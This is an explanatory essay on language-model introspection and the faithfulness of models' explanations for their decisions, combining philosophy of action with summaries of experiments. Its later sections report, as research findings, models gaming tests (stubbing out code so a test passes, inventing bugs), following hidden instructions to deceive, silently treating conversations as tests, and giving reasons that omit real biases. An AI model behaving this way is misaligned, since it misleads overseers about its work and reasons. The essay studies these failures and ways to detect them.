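Concept injection avoids this first flaw, since the planted pattern appears nowhere in the text. But Singh and colleagues object that in Lindsey's trials, either nothing unusual happens or someone alters the activations, so a model that detects *anything* odd gets a perfect score. They added a third kind of trial, with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

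Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B both reproduced Lindsey's original pattern, with few false alarms and a fair rate of detection. But they also reported injected thoughts when only the prompt had changed. Given a third possible answer, that the prompt was responsible, they still couldn't distinguish prompt changes from injections. Most of Llama's answers were that a thought had been injected, and most of Qwen's were that nothing had happened.

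*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) reports a related confusion in models that take in images as well as text. The researchers injected a concept and asked the model to list separately what it saw and what had been injected. When the prompt included a sentence explaining the difference, the model correctly reported the concept as injected, and not as visible, in 34.7% of trials. Without that sentence, the figure fell to 10%, and the model reported seeing the concept in 65% of trials. Asking about the injection before the image reduced correct reports to zero.

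These results weaken the claim that models detect injections as such, but they don't show that the models' reports are unrelated to their internal states. A prompt about an obsession presumably makes the activations unusual too, so a model that answers "yes" may be right that something is odd but wrong about its source. Singh and colleagues recognize that a system could monitor its own states without knowing their source. They mainly argue that a much simpler mechanism would give the same answers. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever certain numbers exceeded a threshold would pass Lindsey's test, though few people would call that introspection.

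Results from some smaller models can be explained without even a threshold. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) traced Llama 3.1 8B's apparent success on yes-or-no questions to a general push toward "yes". *Introspection or entropy?* likewise compares how injections affect answers to the introspection question and to unrelated factual questions, and argues that current open models don't introspect.

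The widest check so far is *LLM Introspection* (Shiller, 2026), a study from Eleos AI published on December 4, 2026. Shiller repeated the existing experiments on many models, tested several explanations that don't involve introspection, and examined how much models' answers depend on a learned habit of denying mental states. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can account for much of what looks like introspection, which undermines the case for it. The most plausible candidates for introspection are the leading companies' own models, which outsiders can't test this way, so Shiller says it is up to researchers inside those companies to show that their models are different.

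That seems a fair way to assign the burden. Lindsey's checks for agreeableness were good, and Claude passed them where some open models fail. But the detection trials had no condition in which the prompt alone made Claude's state unusual. The models date from 2025, so the figure for current models may be higher or lower than 20%.

### Training models to describe themselves

Ordinary training seems to teach models little about themselves. Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don't know who they are*, asked recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI which model they were, without the hidden instructions that normally tell them. The models could name their family, such as Claude, but not their version. They also underestimated their abilities. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 gave itself about the same capability score as the much smaller Haiku 5.5. Variengien suggests that models build their picture of themselves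 more from what people wrote about earlier AI systems than from their own behavior.

Researchers have tried training models to describe themselves. In 2024, Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own answers to hypothetical questions, and trained a second model on the first model's answers to make the same predictions. The first model predicted its own answers better than the second did, which the researchers took as evidence that it had privileged access to information about itself.

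A model could predict its own answers better than another model does without introspecting. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that the two models may differ in other ways that could produce the gap. Song and colleagues compared models of varying similarity and found that a model predicts similar models better than dissimilar ones, but has no further advantage in predicting itself. Singh and colleagues add that a model could predict its answer by working it out. A person can predict whether they will accept a cup of tea by considering whether they want one, but this doesn't tell them why they want it.

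Plunkett and colleagues (2025) came closer to the recruiter's question. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose between options such as apartments according to randomly generated weights:

*score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …*

Each *x* is an option's rating on one factor, and each *w* is how much that factor counts. Suppose natural light has a weight of 5 and quiet a weight of 1. An apartment rated 8 for light and 3 for quiet scores 43, so it beats one rated 4 for light and 9 for quiet, which scores 29. The models saw examples of choices but never the weights. When the researchers asked how much each factor mattered, the models gave fairly accurate figures without looking back at any of their choices. They couldn't have worked these out from common knowledge about apartments, because the weights were random.

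This is the best evidence that a model can report what drives its decisions, and the model did better than the participants in Nisbett and Bellows's experiment. But the evidence concerns a model's general policy, and the researchers note that the reports may come from knowledge stored during training rather than from monitoring a decision as it happens. Similarly, a loan officer can recite the bank's rules correctly without knowing that an applicant's accent swayed a particular decision.

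Further training on describing the weights made the models' reports more accurate, even for decisions the training had not covered. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Belinda Li and colleagues (2025) taught models to describe their internal features and to say which parts of a prompt had influenced an answer. The models could then answer new questions of these kinds, and they generally explained their own computations better than a different model could, even a more capable one. Song and colleagues ask for this comparison, although a model also has the advantage of storing information in the same format as the computations it is describing.

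The skill doesn't always carry over so well. Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman, in *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling*, trained a small open model until it detected every injection and named the planted concept 84% of the time. But training on detection alone did little to improve naming, and neither kind of training helped much with other tasks, such as controlling which concepts the model represents. Together, these studies suggest that training a model on one kind of report can carry over to new cases of the same kind, and sometimes to related decisions, but doesn't produce a general ability to introspect.

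All of this training relied on answers the researchers already knew, because they had set the weights, planted the concepts or measured the influences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need known answers. It trains two copies of a model, one to describe a set of activations in words and the other to rebuild the activations from that description. The closer the rebuilt activations are to the originals, the more of their information the description must carry. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, this method helped reveal cases in which Claude represented a conversation as a test without writing that it did.

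A separately trained copy of the model produces the descriptions, so they are closer to a measurement than to a self-report. The training also rewards only successful rebuilding, which is possible even when a description is unfaithful.

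## What kind of thing an after-the-fact explanation is

Whether an explanation is any good depends partly on what the person asking "why?" wants to know. Suppose a tired recruiter at the warehouse firm reads the last profile of the day less generously than the first. The recruiter rejects the candidate, thinking that anyone so experienced will ask for too much money. When a colleague asks why, the recruiter mentions the missing experience with inventory software. The tiredness, the worry about pay and the missing software may all be real, but they answer different questions:

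| Question | Answer in this case | What would make the answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| What caused the decision? | The recruiter was tired | A rested recruiter would have decided the same way |
| For what reason did the recruiter reject the candidate? | The candidate would ask for too much money | The thought about pay played no part |
| What justifies the decision? | The posting asks for inventory software and the profile lists none | The profile does list it, or the job doesn't need it |

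A decision can have a cause that doesn't justify it, such as a recruiter's tiredness when rejecting a candidate. Anyone who has the job posting and the candidate's profile can also offer a justification for the decision, though it may have played no part in causing it.

The philosophical paper *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) defines explaining something as communicating information that lets an audience reach a justified understanding of it. An explanation of an act may cite motivating reasons, which the person acted on, or justifying reasons, which support the act. The recruiter's colleague now understands why the rejection is defensible, but is wrong about why it happened.

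### Having a reason and acting on it

The philosopher Donald Davidson made the classic case for separating these in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963). For Davidson, a reason for acting combines something a person wants with a belief about how to get it. The recruiter wants someone who can start without training and believes that this candidate would need some. The recruiter therefore has a reason to reject the candidate, and does so. But the worry about pay may have caused the rejection, in which case the thought about training was present but made no difference.

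Davidson concluded that a person can have a reason for an action, and perform the action, without acting *because* of that reason. He held that the reason that explains the action differs from the person's other reasons in having caused it, so an explanation by reasons is also a causal explanation.

Causing the action isn't quite enough, as Davidson later pointed out. In his example, a climber is holding another man on a rope and realizes that letting go would save his own life. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His wish and belief caused the fall, but he didn't drop the man for that reason.

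The same gap can occur with a model. A model might tend to reject short profiles, whatever they contain. Adding a line about inventory software could then reverse a rejection by making the profile longer. In that case the missing line would be a cause of the rejection, but the model would not have rejected the applicant for lacking a skill. To test whether the length or the skill made the difference, someone would have to add a line of the same length about something irrelevant.

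Elizabeth Anscombe had taken a different view in *Intention* (1957). She held that an action is intentional if the question "why?" applies to it in a sense that calls for a reason rather than a cause. A face at the window may cause someone to jump, but the person has no purpose in jumping. By contrast, a man working a pump can say that he is moving his arm to pump water, pumping to fill a house's tank, and filling the tank to poison the people inside. His answers arrange what he is doing as means and ends. He can give them without observing himself, whereas a bystander would have to watch him.

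On Anscombe's view, someone who asks which mental event came before the decision misunderstands what a reason is. But her account makes it hard to say what is wrong with the recruiter's reply, because saving on training and saving on pay are both intelligible purposes for the rejection. On Davidson's account, the real reason is the one that caused the rejection. A rejected applicant who suspects discrimination wants to know which reason that was.

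Anscombe's account also assumes that speakers know what they are doing, and the evidence that language models know this about themselves is weak. Some philosophers would add that a model has no wants or beliefs and so never acts for reasons. Even if they are right, we can still ask a more modest version of Davidson's question, which is whether the model represented the missing experience and whether that representation led to the "no" because of what it represents. Questions like this have a factual answer for at least some of a model's outputs. When researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" inside Claude, for example, the number of legs it gave changed to match.

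### A justification that stands without its history

Sometimes we can judge a conclusion without knowing how someone reached it. Archimedes worked out the volume of a sphere by imagining thin slices of solids balancing on a lever. He didn't regard this as a proof, so he published a geometrical argument that doesn't mention the lever. A reader can check each step of that proof, and if the steps are valid, the result is true however he first found it. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach later named this distinction the "context of discovery" and the "context of justification".

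Archimedes's proof is an after-the-fact explanation, and it isn't dishonest, because it isn't meant as a record of his thinking. The same is true of a model's proof. Readers go wrong when they take the proof as evidence of how the model found the result.

The reasons for rejecting a job applicant don't settle the matter the way a proof does. Missing software experience counts against the candidate, but ten years in logistics may count in their favor. If two applicants both lack the software experience and the firm rejects only one, it could have given that reason for rejecting either, so the reason can't explain why only one was rejected. How the firm reached its decision therefore matters even when the stated reason is a good one.

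It is also easy to give good reasons for a decision one would not have made. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a test in which researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes with no agreed right answer, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food. They then started a new reply for it with the option it had not preferred, and the model argued for that option in 88% of cases. When the planted answer was instead an error about a fact or about other people's preferences, the model defended it in only 3% of cases.

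On the preference questions, the word "BUT" showed up strongly just after the planted choice in the Jacobian lens, a tool that lists words a model is disposed to produce. The researchers interpreted this as an internal objection that the model didn't state. That interpretation goes a little beyond what a single word in a readout can show. Still, someone reading one of the model's arguments for the planted choice couldn't tell that the model leaned the other way.

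Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, distinguishes between predicting a choice, giving a sensible rationale for it, and explaining it. A model should be credited with an explanation only if its account tracks what generated or shaped the choice and the evidence rules out weaker possibilities. The paper concerns language models that explain *people's* choices, but its standard applies equally well to a model's own choices.

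The explanation may have been written without any knowledge of how the decision was made. Someone who saw only the job posting, the applicant's profile and the rejection could write the same paragraph about inventory software.

### Rationalization as failure or as learning

People rationalize when they act without knowing why and then make up a respectable reason. Psychologists usually treat this as a failure of self-knowledge. Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, accepts that the reason is made up but argues that making it up is useful. Instincts, habits and social norms influence much of what people do. They don't work by weighing beliefs and desires, but they contain information because evolution, experience and culture have shaped them. A person who asks what beliefs and desires would have made an action sensible, and then adopts them, makes some of that information available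 for later reasoning.

In one of Cushman's examples, a person who knows nothing about snakes recoils from one by instinct, then concludes that snakes are dangerous. This belief didn't cause the recoil, so it is false as an explanation of it, but it is true of many snakes and will help the person plan.

Cushman compares the inference to Bayes' rule:

*P(belief | action) ∝ P(action | belief) × P(belief)*

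The left side is how likely the belief is after the action. The right side is the chance of acting that way if the belief were true, times how likely the belief seemed beforehand. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the person starts out 20% confident that snakes are dangerous, and would recoil 90% of the time if they were and 10% of the time if they were not. The two products are 0.18 and 0.08, so confidence in the danger rises to 0.18 / 0.26, or about 69%. The belief that snakes shoot crossbows would explain the recoil just as well, but it stays unlikely because the last term, how likely it seemed beforehand, is so small.

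The calculation treats the action as if a belief had produced it, which is why Cushman calls the result a "useful fiction". The theory also goes further than the older idea that people guess at their own motives as an observer would. In experiments where people choose between two items they value about equally, they report liking the chosen one more and also choose it more often later.

In one of the replies published with the article, Audun Dahl and Talia Waltzer argue that rationalization is rare. One of Cushman's main examples is a study that tricked people into thinking they had chosen one of two holiday destinations they had rated equally. Their rating of the supposed choice rose by an average of 0.08 points on a six-point scale, which is far too small a change to show that people routinely invent their preferences.

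Dahl and Waltzer also describe evidence that stated reasons can guide judgments. In one study, 81% of people said it would be wrong to push a man to his death to save five others, and nearly half of them reasoned that he had nothing to do with the situation. When the researchers changed the story so that he had tried to kill the five, only 27% called it wrong. Judgments changed when the consideration people had named changed, which is stronger evidence that their reasons were real than any explanation, however fluent. But this is a result about groups, and it doesn't identify which individuals reported their reasons correctly.

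Jonathan Ellis and Eric Schwitzgebel accept that rationalization is common but think Cushman describes an atypical kind. In their example, a cashier hands Dana $20 in change instead of $1. Before keeping the money, Dana reasons that such a careless cashier deserves the loss and that the shop sold her a damp newspaper last week. This reasoning helps her permit herself to keep it. Self-interest drives her reasoning, though she doesn't mention it. If someone refuted the point about the newspaper, she would find another reason to keep the money.

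The most serious harm of a false reason is that it makes argument pointless. An applicant who hears that the problem was inventory software may take a course in it and apply again, but the course won't help if the software was never the real obstacle.

Jason D'Cruz adds that false beliefs lead to bad plans. A scientist whose colleagues criticize her research may tell herself that they can't grasp its originality, and then stick to a failing program until she loses the career she wanted. Cushman concedes that rationalization sometimes does harm and claims only that it helps on average. As D'Cruz says, that is an empirical bet, which depends on how often people get real information from rationalizing and how often they flatter themselves.

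*Rationalization may improve predictability rather than accuracy* (Stanford, Thomas and Sarnecka, 2020) suggests a different benefit. People who bring their beliefs into line with their actions are easier to predict, which makes them better partners, whether or not the beliefs are true. Cushman accepts in his response that rationalization has such social uses, and adds that reasons are more useful to other people than instructions. Someone with a peanut allergy is better off hearing "I eat these cookies because I love the peanuts in them" than "Eat these cookies!"

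The peanut example works because the reason is true of the cookies, and it would work just as well if the speaker really ate them out of habit. For many purposes, then, people can use a stated reason without caring whether it is the real one. But the benefits Cushman describes all apply to later decisions, so they don't help someone who wants to know why an earlier decision went against them.

### The parity argument

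If people's explanations are often made up after the fact, it may seem unfair to complain that a model's are too. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* is a main source of this argument. It contends that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent people are. Applied to language models, the argument runs as follows:

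1. People often explain their decisions after the fact, without access to what caused them.
2. We accept their explanations anyway.
3. A model's after-the-fact explanations are no worse in any way that matters.
4. We should hold explanations that are equally good to the same standard.
5. So we should accept a model's explanations.

The psychological evidence supports the claim that people's stated reasons often, though not always, differ from what motivates them. The study of the man and the five others shows that the two can match.

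In everyday life, we do accept people's explanations. *Non-Asimov Explanations Regulating AI through Transparency* (2021) observes that lawyers' and regulators' first instinct is to accept a human explanation and reject a similar one for an AI system. It argues that the two are more alike than they look, and that the certainty human explanations seem to offer is false.

When the stakes are high, however, institutions don't rely only on a decision-maker's word. Employers use interview panels and keep records, courts allow cross-examination, and some laws require more than a plausible reason. More importantly, accepting people's explanations doesn't show that we should accept them. If those explanations are as unreliable as the argument requires, we could treat people and models equally by trusting both less. The argument's conclusion follows only if our trust in people is justified, and the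 evidence that their explanations are unreliable counts against that.

Most of the dispute is about whether a model's explanations are as good as a person's in the ways that matter. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) argues that critics expect the wrong thing, because someone who asks "why did you say that?" usually wants reasons that would make sense of the answer, not a list of activations. On this view, a model can supply such reasons, and they are correct if they fit the facts of the subject. People don't report the activity of their neurons when they explain a remark either. According to Choi, both people and models explain the content of what they said, and neither can see the mechanism behind it.

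*Deep opacity and AI* (2025) agrees that "why?" asks for a justification in terms of reasons and not only for a cause. But it argues that the people who use a system, rather than the system itself, need to be able to explain the decisions they base on it. Expecting an AI to explain its reasoning would, in the paper's view, require far more moral autonomy than we currently attribute to such systems.

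This suggests a legitimate use for the model's paragraph about inventory software. The recruiter can check it against the posting and the profile, agree that the gap is disqualifying, and reject the candidate for that reason, which is then the recruiter's own. If the recruiter passes the paragraph on without checking it, their actual reason for rejecting the candidate is that the model answered "no".

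Sarkar, who calls a model's self-explanations "exoplanations", had already conceded part of Choi's point, acknowledging that people rarely explain themselves by citing psychological or neurological mechanisms and that their explanations still serve their purpose. But Sarkar objects that users take a model's explanation for more than a justification. Because it is worded confidently and presented as an explanation, they treat it as having special authority over the answer it explains.

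Sarkar's example is the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had tried to check a case by asking ChatGPT whether it was real, and ChatGPT replied that it was and that it could be found in legal databases. The lawyer was checking a fact rather than asking for reasons, so the example supports the objection only indirectly, by showing someone treating a model's second output as independent evidence for its first. Sarkar recommends that a chatbot open its reply with a warning that it can't explain its own behavior, and then offer arguments for and against the answer. Such arguments can help a user think critically about the answer even if they have nothing to do with how the model produced it.

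Choi is right that nobody wants the activations read out. But the choice between content and mechanism leaves out the reason the decider acted on. When the recruiter asks "why did you reject this candidate?", the answer should be in ordinary words and should name what made the difference. The question is about both content and cause. An answer that names the wrong cause is mistaken, however sensible it sounds, whether it comes from a person or a model.

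We also have evidence about people's decisions beyond what they say about themselves. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence*, which concerns AI in medicine, points out that we know many of the social norms behind human decisions, which makes them easier to understand than an AI system's. It also questions why the explanation has to come from whoever made the decision. If a profession's habits explain a pattern of unfair decisions, an outsider can discover that without anyone admitting it. Outsiders can also test a model's answers by changing the profile. This weakens the parity argument because it makes self-explanation less important for both people and models.

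### Reasons that bind the person who gives them

The parity argument also leaves out what happens after someone gives a reason. Suppose the recruiter tells a colleague that the candidate had no experience with inventory software, and the next day recommends someone else who has none either. The colleague will probably object. To avoid that, the recruiter has to start checking for this experience or find a reason to make an exception. The stated reason can therefore affect later decisions even though it played no part in the first.

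Philosophers such as Victoria McGeer and Tadeusz Zawidzki think that when people state their beliefs and reasons, they often describe themselves and also commit themselves to act in ways that fit the description. McGeer calls this function "regulative".

In an example from Anscombe, a man goes shopping with a list while a detective follows and writes down what he buys. If the detective writes "butter" when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the detective's record. If the man's own list says "butter", the mistake is in what he bought, and he can't correct it by changing the list. A stated reason can serve as a record of a past decision, like the detective's, and as a guide to future ones, like the shopping list.

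Some evidence for this comes from the same kind of experiment that exposes confabulation. When researchers asked people to choose again between the same two faces, those who had missed a swap tended to pick the face they had defended rather than the one they had first chosen. In a 2018 study, Strandberg and colleagues gave people false feedback about their answers to political questions. Many didn't notice, and their attitudes shifted toward the false answers. The shift was still there a week later, especially among those who had explained the supposed answer in their own words.

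This is the strongest reason for treating people's explanations differently, but it has limits. The commitment doesn't help the first candidate, who was still rejected for some other reason. It can also be weak, because people break their own rules, and Dana would find a new excuse. And it makes people consistent without making them fair, since a recruiter who gives a bad reason and sticks to it will reject more people for it.

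A language model that screens applicants has no such commitment. Explaining a rejection doesn't change the model's weights. The explanation can influence later answers in the same conversation because it becomes part of the text the model processes. But screening software normally starts a fresh prompt for each applicant, so what the model wrote about one applicant isn't in the prompt for the next.

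### Training a model on what it would say

Anthropic's researchers found that training can create a connection between the principles a model states and what it does. They reasoned that if a model thinks with the same representations it uses to speak, then changing what it would say about a situation should change how it handles that situation, even when nobody asks. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes how they tested this on Claude Haiku 4.5:

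1. They let the model work on ten thousand tasks and stopped it at a random point in each. In some cases it had already done something wrong.
2. They inserted a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"
3. They gave the model twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave, and had it write a few paragraphs applying the relevant ones to the task.
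4. They removed the principles from the prompt and trained the model to write those paragraphs without them.

In one example, the model had stopped a software test from failing by replacing the code that saves a form with a line that does nothing useful. In the paragraphs it learned to write, the model called this deceptive.

The training adjusted the weights to reduce

*L = −Σ log p(tokenₜ | all earlier text)*

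where the sum covers only the tokens of the reflection. The model received no direct training on how to do the tasks themselves. The researchers then tested it in new situations without ever asking it to reflect.

One test used 27 long records in which an AI agent had looked for software bugs, found none, and created one by editing the code. The model had to continue each record with a short progress report. Another test used 100 role-plays with a hidden instruction to deceive, such as one telling a legal assistant to exaggerate risks so that clients would pay more. A language model graded the replies from 0 (honest) to 1 (deceptive).

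To find out whether the new principles were responsible, the researchers looked for words connected with ethics and reflection, such as "honestly" and "truth", that had become more active inside the model after training. They then removed the activity along those word directions and ran the tests again:

| Test and condition | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Invented bug | 0.25 | 0.07 |
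| Invented bug, ethics words removed | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Hidden instruction | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Hidden instruction, ethics words removed | 0.48 | 0.23 |

On the invented bugs, removing the words eliminated nearly all of the improvement and left the original model unchanged, which is good evidence that the trained concepts caused the improvement. The role-play results are less clear. Removing the words made both models more deceptive, so the gap between them shrank only from 0.33 to 0.25. Most of the improvement there must have come from other concepts or from changes the lens doesn't detect.

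The experiment shows that a model's stated principles can regulate its behavior, in a way that partly resembles Cushman's useful fiction. The paragraphs did not report the model's reasons for what it had done, because the model wrote them with Anthropic's principles in front of it. Training then made those principles influence what it did next.

This still differs greatly from what happens to the recruiter. Giving a reason once can commit a person to it, because they remember it and other people hold them to it. The model needed thousands of training examples, and its developer chose the principles. The experiment also tested general principles of honesty, not whether a model that cites inventory software when rejecting one applicant will apply that criterion to the next. The warehouse firm could make that happen by adding the criterion to every later prompt or by training the model on it.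 Either way, the firm would be making the commitment and would have to check whether the model's later decisions followed it.

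## What a model's explanation of a decision is evidence for

An unreliable explanation can still be evidence, as an unreliable witness's statement can. Its value depends on how often the model would write the same thing if it weren't true. Suppose the warehouse recruiter wants to know whether a six-month gap in the applicant's work history contributed to the "no". Suppose also that the model mentions such gaps in 25% of the rejections where the gap mattered and in 5% of those where it didn't. A mention is then five times as likely if the gap mattered. This number is called the likelihood ratio, and it tells the recruiter how far to shift the odds:

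*odds after a mention = odds before × P(mention | mattered) / P(mention | did not matter)*

If the odds that the gap mattered start even, a mention raises them to 5 to 1, or a probability of about 83%. If the model doesn't mention the gap, the ratio is 75% divided by 95%, or 0.79, and the probability falls only to about 44%. The omission is weak evidence because this model usually omits gaps whether or not they mattered.

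The probability also depends on how often gaps contribute to rejections. If they contribute to only one rejection in ten, the probability that the gap contributed rises from 10% to about 36% when the explanation mentions it, so the gap still probably made no difference.

### Where the rates come from

The 25% and 5% are assumptions. Hint tests measure only how often a model mentions an influence that mattered, which is half of the ratio. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues measured both halves in *Would this change your answer?* (2026). They gave models exam questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, and kept cases in which the model gave the hinted answer. In half of these the model would have given that answer anyway. They then asked the model whether removing the hint would change its answer. They also put the question to Claude Opus 4.8, which saw only the conversation. The last two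 columns of the table apply the formula, starting from even odds:

| Who answers | "Yes" when the hint mattered | "Yes" when it didn't | Chance it mattered after a "yes" | Chance it mattered after a "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B, about itself | 19% | 1% | 95% | 45% |
| The same model after training | 45% | 1% | 98% | 36% |
| Opus 4.8, about Qwen3.5-397B | 62% | 3% | 95% | 28% |
| Qwen3-8B, about itself | 99% | 99% | 50% | 50% |
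| The same model after training | 83% | 53% | 61% | 27% |
| Opus 4.8, about Qwen3-8B | 75% | 10% | 88% | 22% |

The small model said "yes" almost every time, so its answer was uninformative, although a test that counted only admissions would have scored it at 99%. The large model's "yes" was strong evidence, but its "no" was nearly uninformative. The 1% represents one or two cases out of 150, so the 95% is approximate. Training on the effects of prompt edits in ordinary conversations helped both models. Opus, which had no access to either model's activations, still did better than either model did before this training. The test's design may have helped Opus, because the hinted answer was more often correct in the cases where the hint made no difference.

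These rates apply to only one kind of question. When the hint was a user's opinion about who had behaved badly in a personal story, the large model almost never said "yes", whether or not the opinion had swayed it. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) describes a trade-off in which wordier explanations mention more of the factors that influenced the decision, but also more that didn't. A model can also mention a factor without admitting that it had any influence. In the loan experiment by Arcuschin and colleagues, Grok 4.1 Fast often brought up an applicant's background only to dismiss it as irrelevant.

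If developers reward explanations that people find convincing, a model may learn to mention whatever sounds relevant. The warehouse posting lists inventory software as a qualification and the applicant's profile doesn't include it, so the model might cite this gap in 90% of the rejections where it mattered and 80% of those where it didn't. If the recruiter had put the probability that the gap mattered at 50%, a mention would then raise it to only 53%. The same training could teach the model never to cite an applicant's name, and the recruiter could then learn nothing about the name's influence from its absence in an explanation.

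Developers could reward accuracy instead. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses a reward of 1 when an explanation mentions a factor that influenced the decision or omits one that didn't, and 0 otherwise. A model can't earn this reward by naming every factor, but the developer has to find out which factors mattered before assigning it.

### Changing the named factor

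A firm that doesn't know these rates can test the stated reason directly. Karvonen and colleagues automated such tests for odd behavior in real conversations. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B explained a short program with a function called randomNum(max, min). The function picks a random whole number from zero up to one less than its first input, then adds its second input. With inputs of 10 and 2, it returns values from 2 to 11, but Gemma said 2 to 9.

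One hypothesis was that the input names "max" and "min" had misled Gemma. It made the mistake in 26 of 30 responses to the original program and in 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b". With "upper" and "lower", which also suggest limits, the error rate was about 57%. Changing the surrounding code made no real difference, which ruled out a rival hypothesis. These tests show which feature of the prompt produced the error, but not what happened inside the model.

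The warehouse firm could do the same by running the profile 30 times unchanged and 30 times with inventory software added. Repeating the runs accounts for randomness in how the model chooses tokens. If the number of "no" answers falls from 28 to 3, the missing software mattered for this applicant. If it stays at 28, the stated reason may still have influenced the decision, because there may have been two reasons that were each enough for a rejection. To test for that, the firm would have to remove both reasons at once.

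This method can't find an influence that nobody has thought of testing. Arcuschin and colleagues had a language model read a sample of applications and propose factors that might matter. For each factor, they made two versions of many applications and counted the pairs in which the decision changed:

*effect = (pairs accepted only with the factor − pairs accepted only without it) / all pairs*

In their hiring test, five of the seven models favored female candidates and five favored names typical of Black Americans, by about 3 to 5 percentage points, in most cases without citing either as a reason. To check the method, the researchers gave Gemma secret instructions to be biased, and the method caught 85% of the planted biases. It can still miss any factor that the proposing model doesn't suggest. An average effect also doesn't identify which applicants it harmed, so the firm would need to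 rerun individual profiles to find out.

### Predicting new decisions

A true explanation should also help someone predict what the model will do in similar cases. If the model rejected an applicant because they lacked software experience, a reader should be able to guess how it will treat a similar applicant who has that experience.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this on 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The models made yes-or-no judgments about short profiles, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is likely to quit. Five other models then predicted each model's answer for a second, real profile that differed in one or two features. They did this once with the explanation of the first answer and once without it. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the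 explanation delivered:

*gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)*

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the explanation has removed 6 of the 20 points of error, a gain of 30%. The gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so every model's explanations carried some information about how it decides. Part of the remaining error came from models answering inconsistently, which no explanation could have predicted.

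Despite the average gain, roughly 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved and killed the men. Anyone relying on the stated principle would have predicted that it would drive on again. Gains were also much smaller on moral dilemmas (6%) than on diabetes (43%).

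Earlier results were worse. *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) tested two small models on twelve topics, including hiring, and found that no type of explanation made the models' behavior easier to predict than having none. Its test was harder because the predictor saw explanations only for other cases and had to work out a general pattern. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), explanations helped both human participants and language models, but the benefit depended on how the researchers chose the new cases. A company that reports such a score for its hiring tool should therefore report which cases it used.

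Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The gain was 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher with a model's own explanation, which they interpret as evidence of privileged access. But the other model had only matched the first on one answer, and an outsider who had studied many of the first model's decisions might have done better. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models on 23,944 examples of how prompt edits changed the behavior of one of them. The other model then predicted the effects of new edits as well as the model whose behavior was being predicted. One study used written explanations and the other used yes-or-no predictions, but together they suggest that a model's advantage in explaining itself is small and that a good record of its past decisions can make up for it.

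### Asking again in different words

A recruiter who can't run tests can still ask the model for its reasons several times in different words. The model's rejection is already in the conversation, so a new question can't change it. If the model gives the missing software as the only reason in one reply and the applicant's distance from the warehouse in another, at least one reply is wrong. Consistent replies prove much less, because a model that guesses the most obvious reason will name inventory software every time.

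The recruiter should reword only the request for reasons, not the original screening prompt. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that rewording a question without changing its meaning can change a model's answer, even when the software always picks the most likely token. If the recruiter reworded the screening prompt, two explanations might differ because the model had made two different decisions. This complicates tests like the one in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026), which compares explanations across three styles of prompt that each produce their own answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites sensitivity to wording as one reason standard tests of faithfulness don't suit models' explanations of themselves.

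In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) examined whether models' reports about themselves stay the same when only the description of their situation changes. Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 each had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt. At each step they rated their state from 1 ("at ease") to 7 ("maximum distress"). In some runs they could use a tool described as clearing "processing strain" and restoring a neutral state. The tool did nothing, and no run completed the task.

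After using the tool, the models lowered their ratings by an average of 1.17 points. A tool with a neutral description produced a smaller drop in every model except Opus, which showed no drop. When Szeider kept the soothing description but made the tool's reply more neutral, the ratings fell by 1.29 points, so the description alone was enough to lower them. Telling the models to ignore such language didn't remove the effect in Gemini or Grok. Given the same instruction, Opus stopped using the tool, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely for a reliable comparison.

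The experiment doesn't show whether a model's explanation of a decision would change if the prompt were only paraphrased. The models rated a state instead of giving reasons, and the two tool descriptions differed in meaning as well as wording. Szeider also points out that the description might have changed the models' internal state, much as a placebo can reduce a patient's pain, in which case the ratings could be accurate. Either way, the ratings changed with a suggestion in the text, even though the task was equally hopeless under both descriptions. A recruiter should therefore avoid leading questions such as "Was it the lack of software experience?"

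### Internal measurements and careful readers

Someone with access to a model's weights can compare its explanation with its activations. Karvonen and colleagues tested how much this helps by having Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and predict whether a proposed edit to the prompt would change another model's behavior. In some trials, Claude could also use one of three tools. One answers questions about the activations, another describes them in words, and the third lists the features active at each token.

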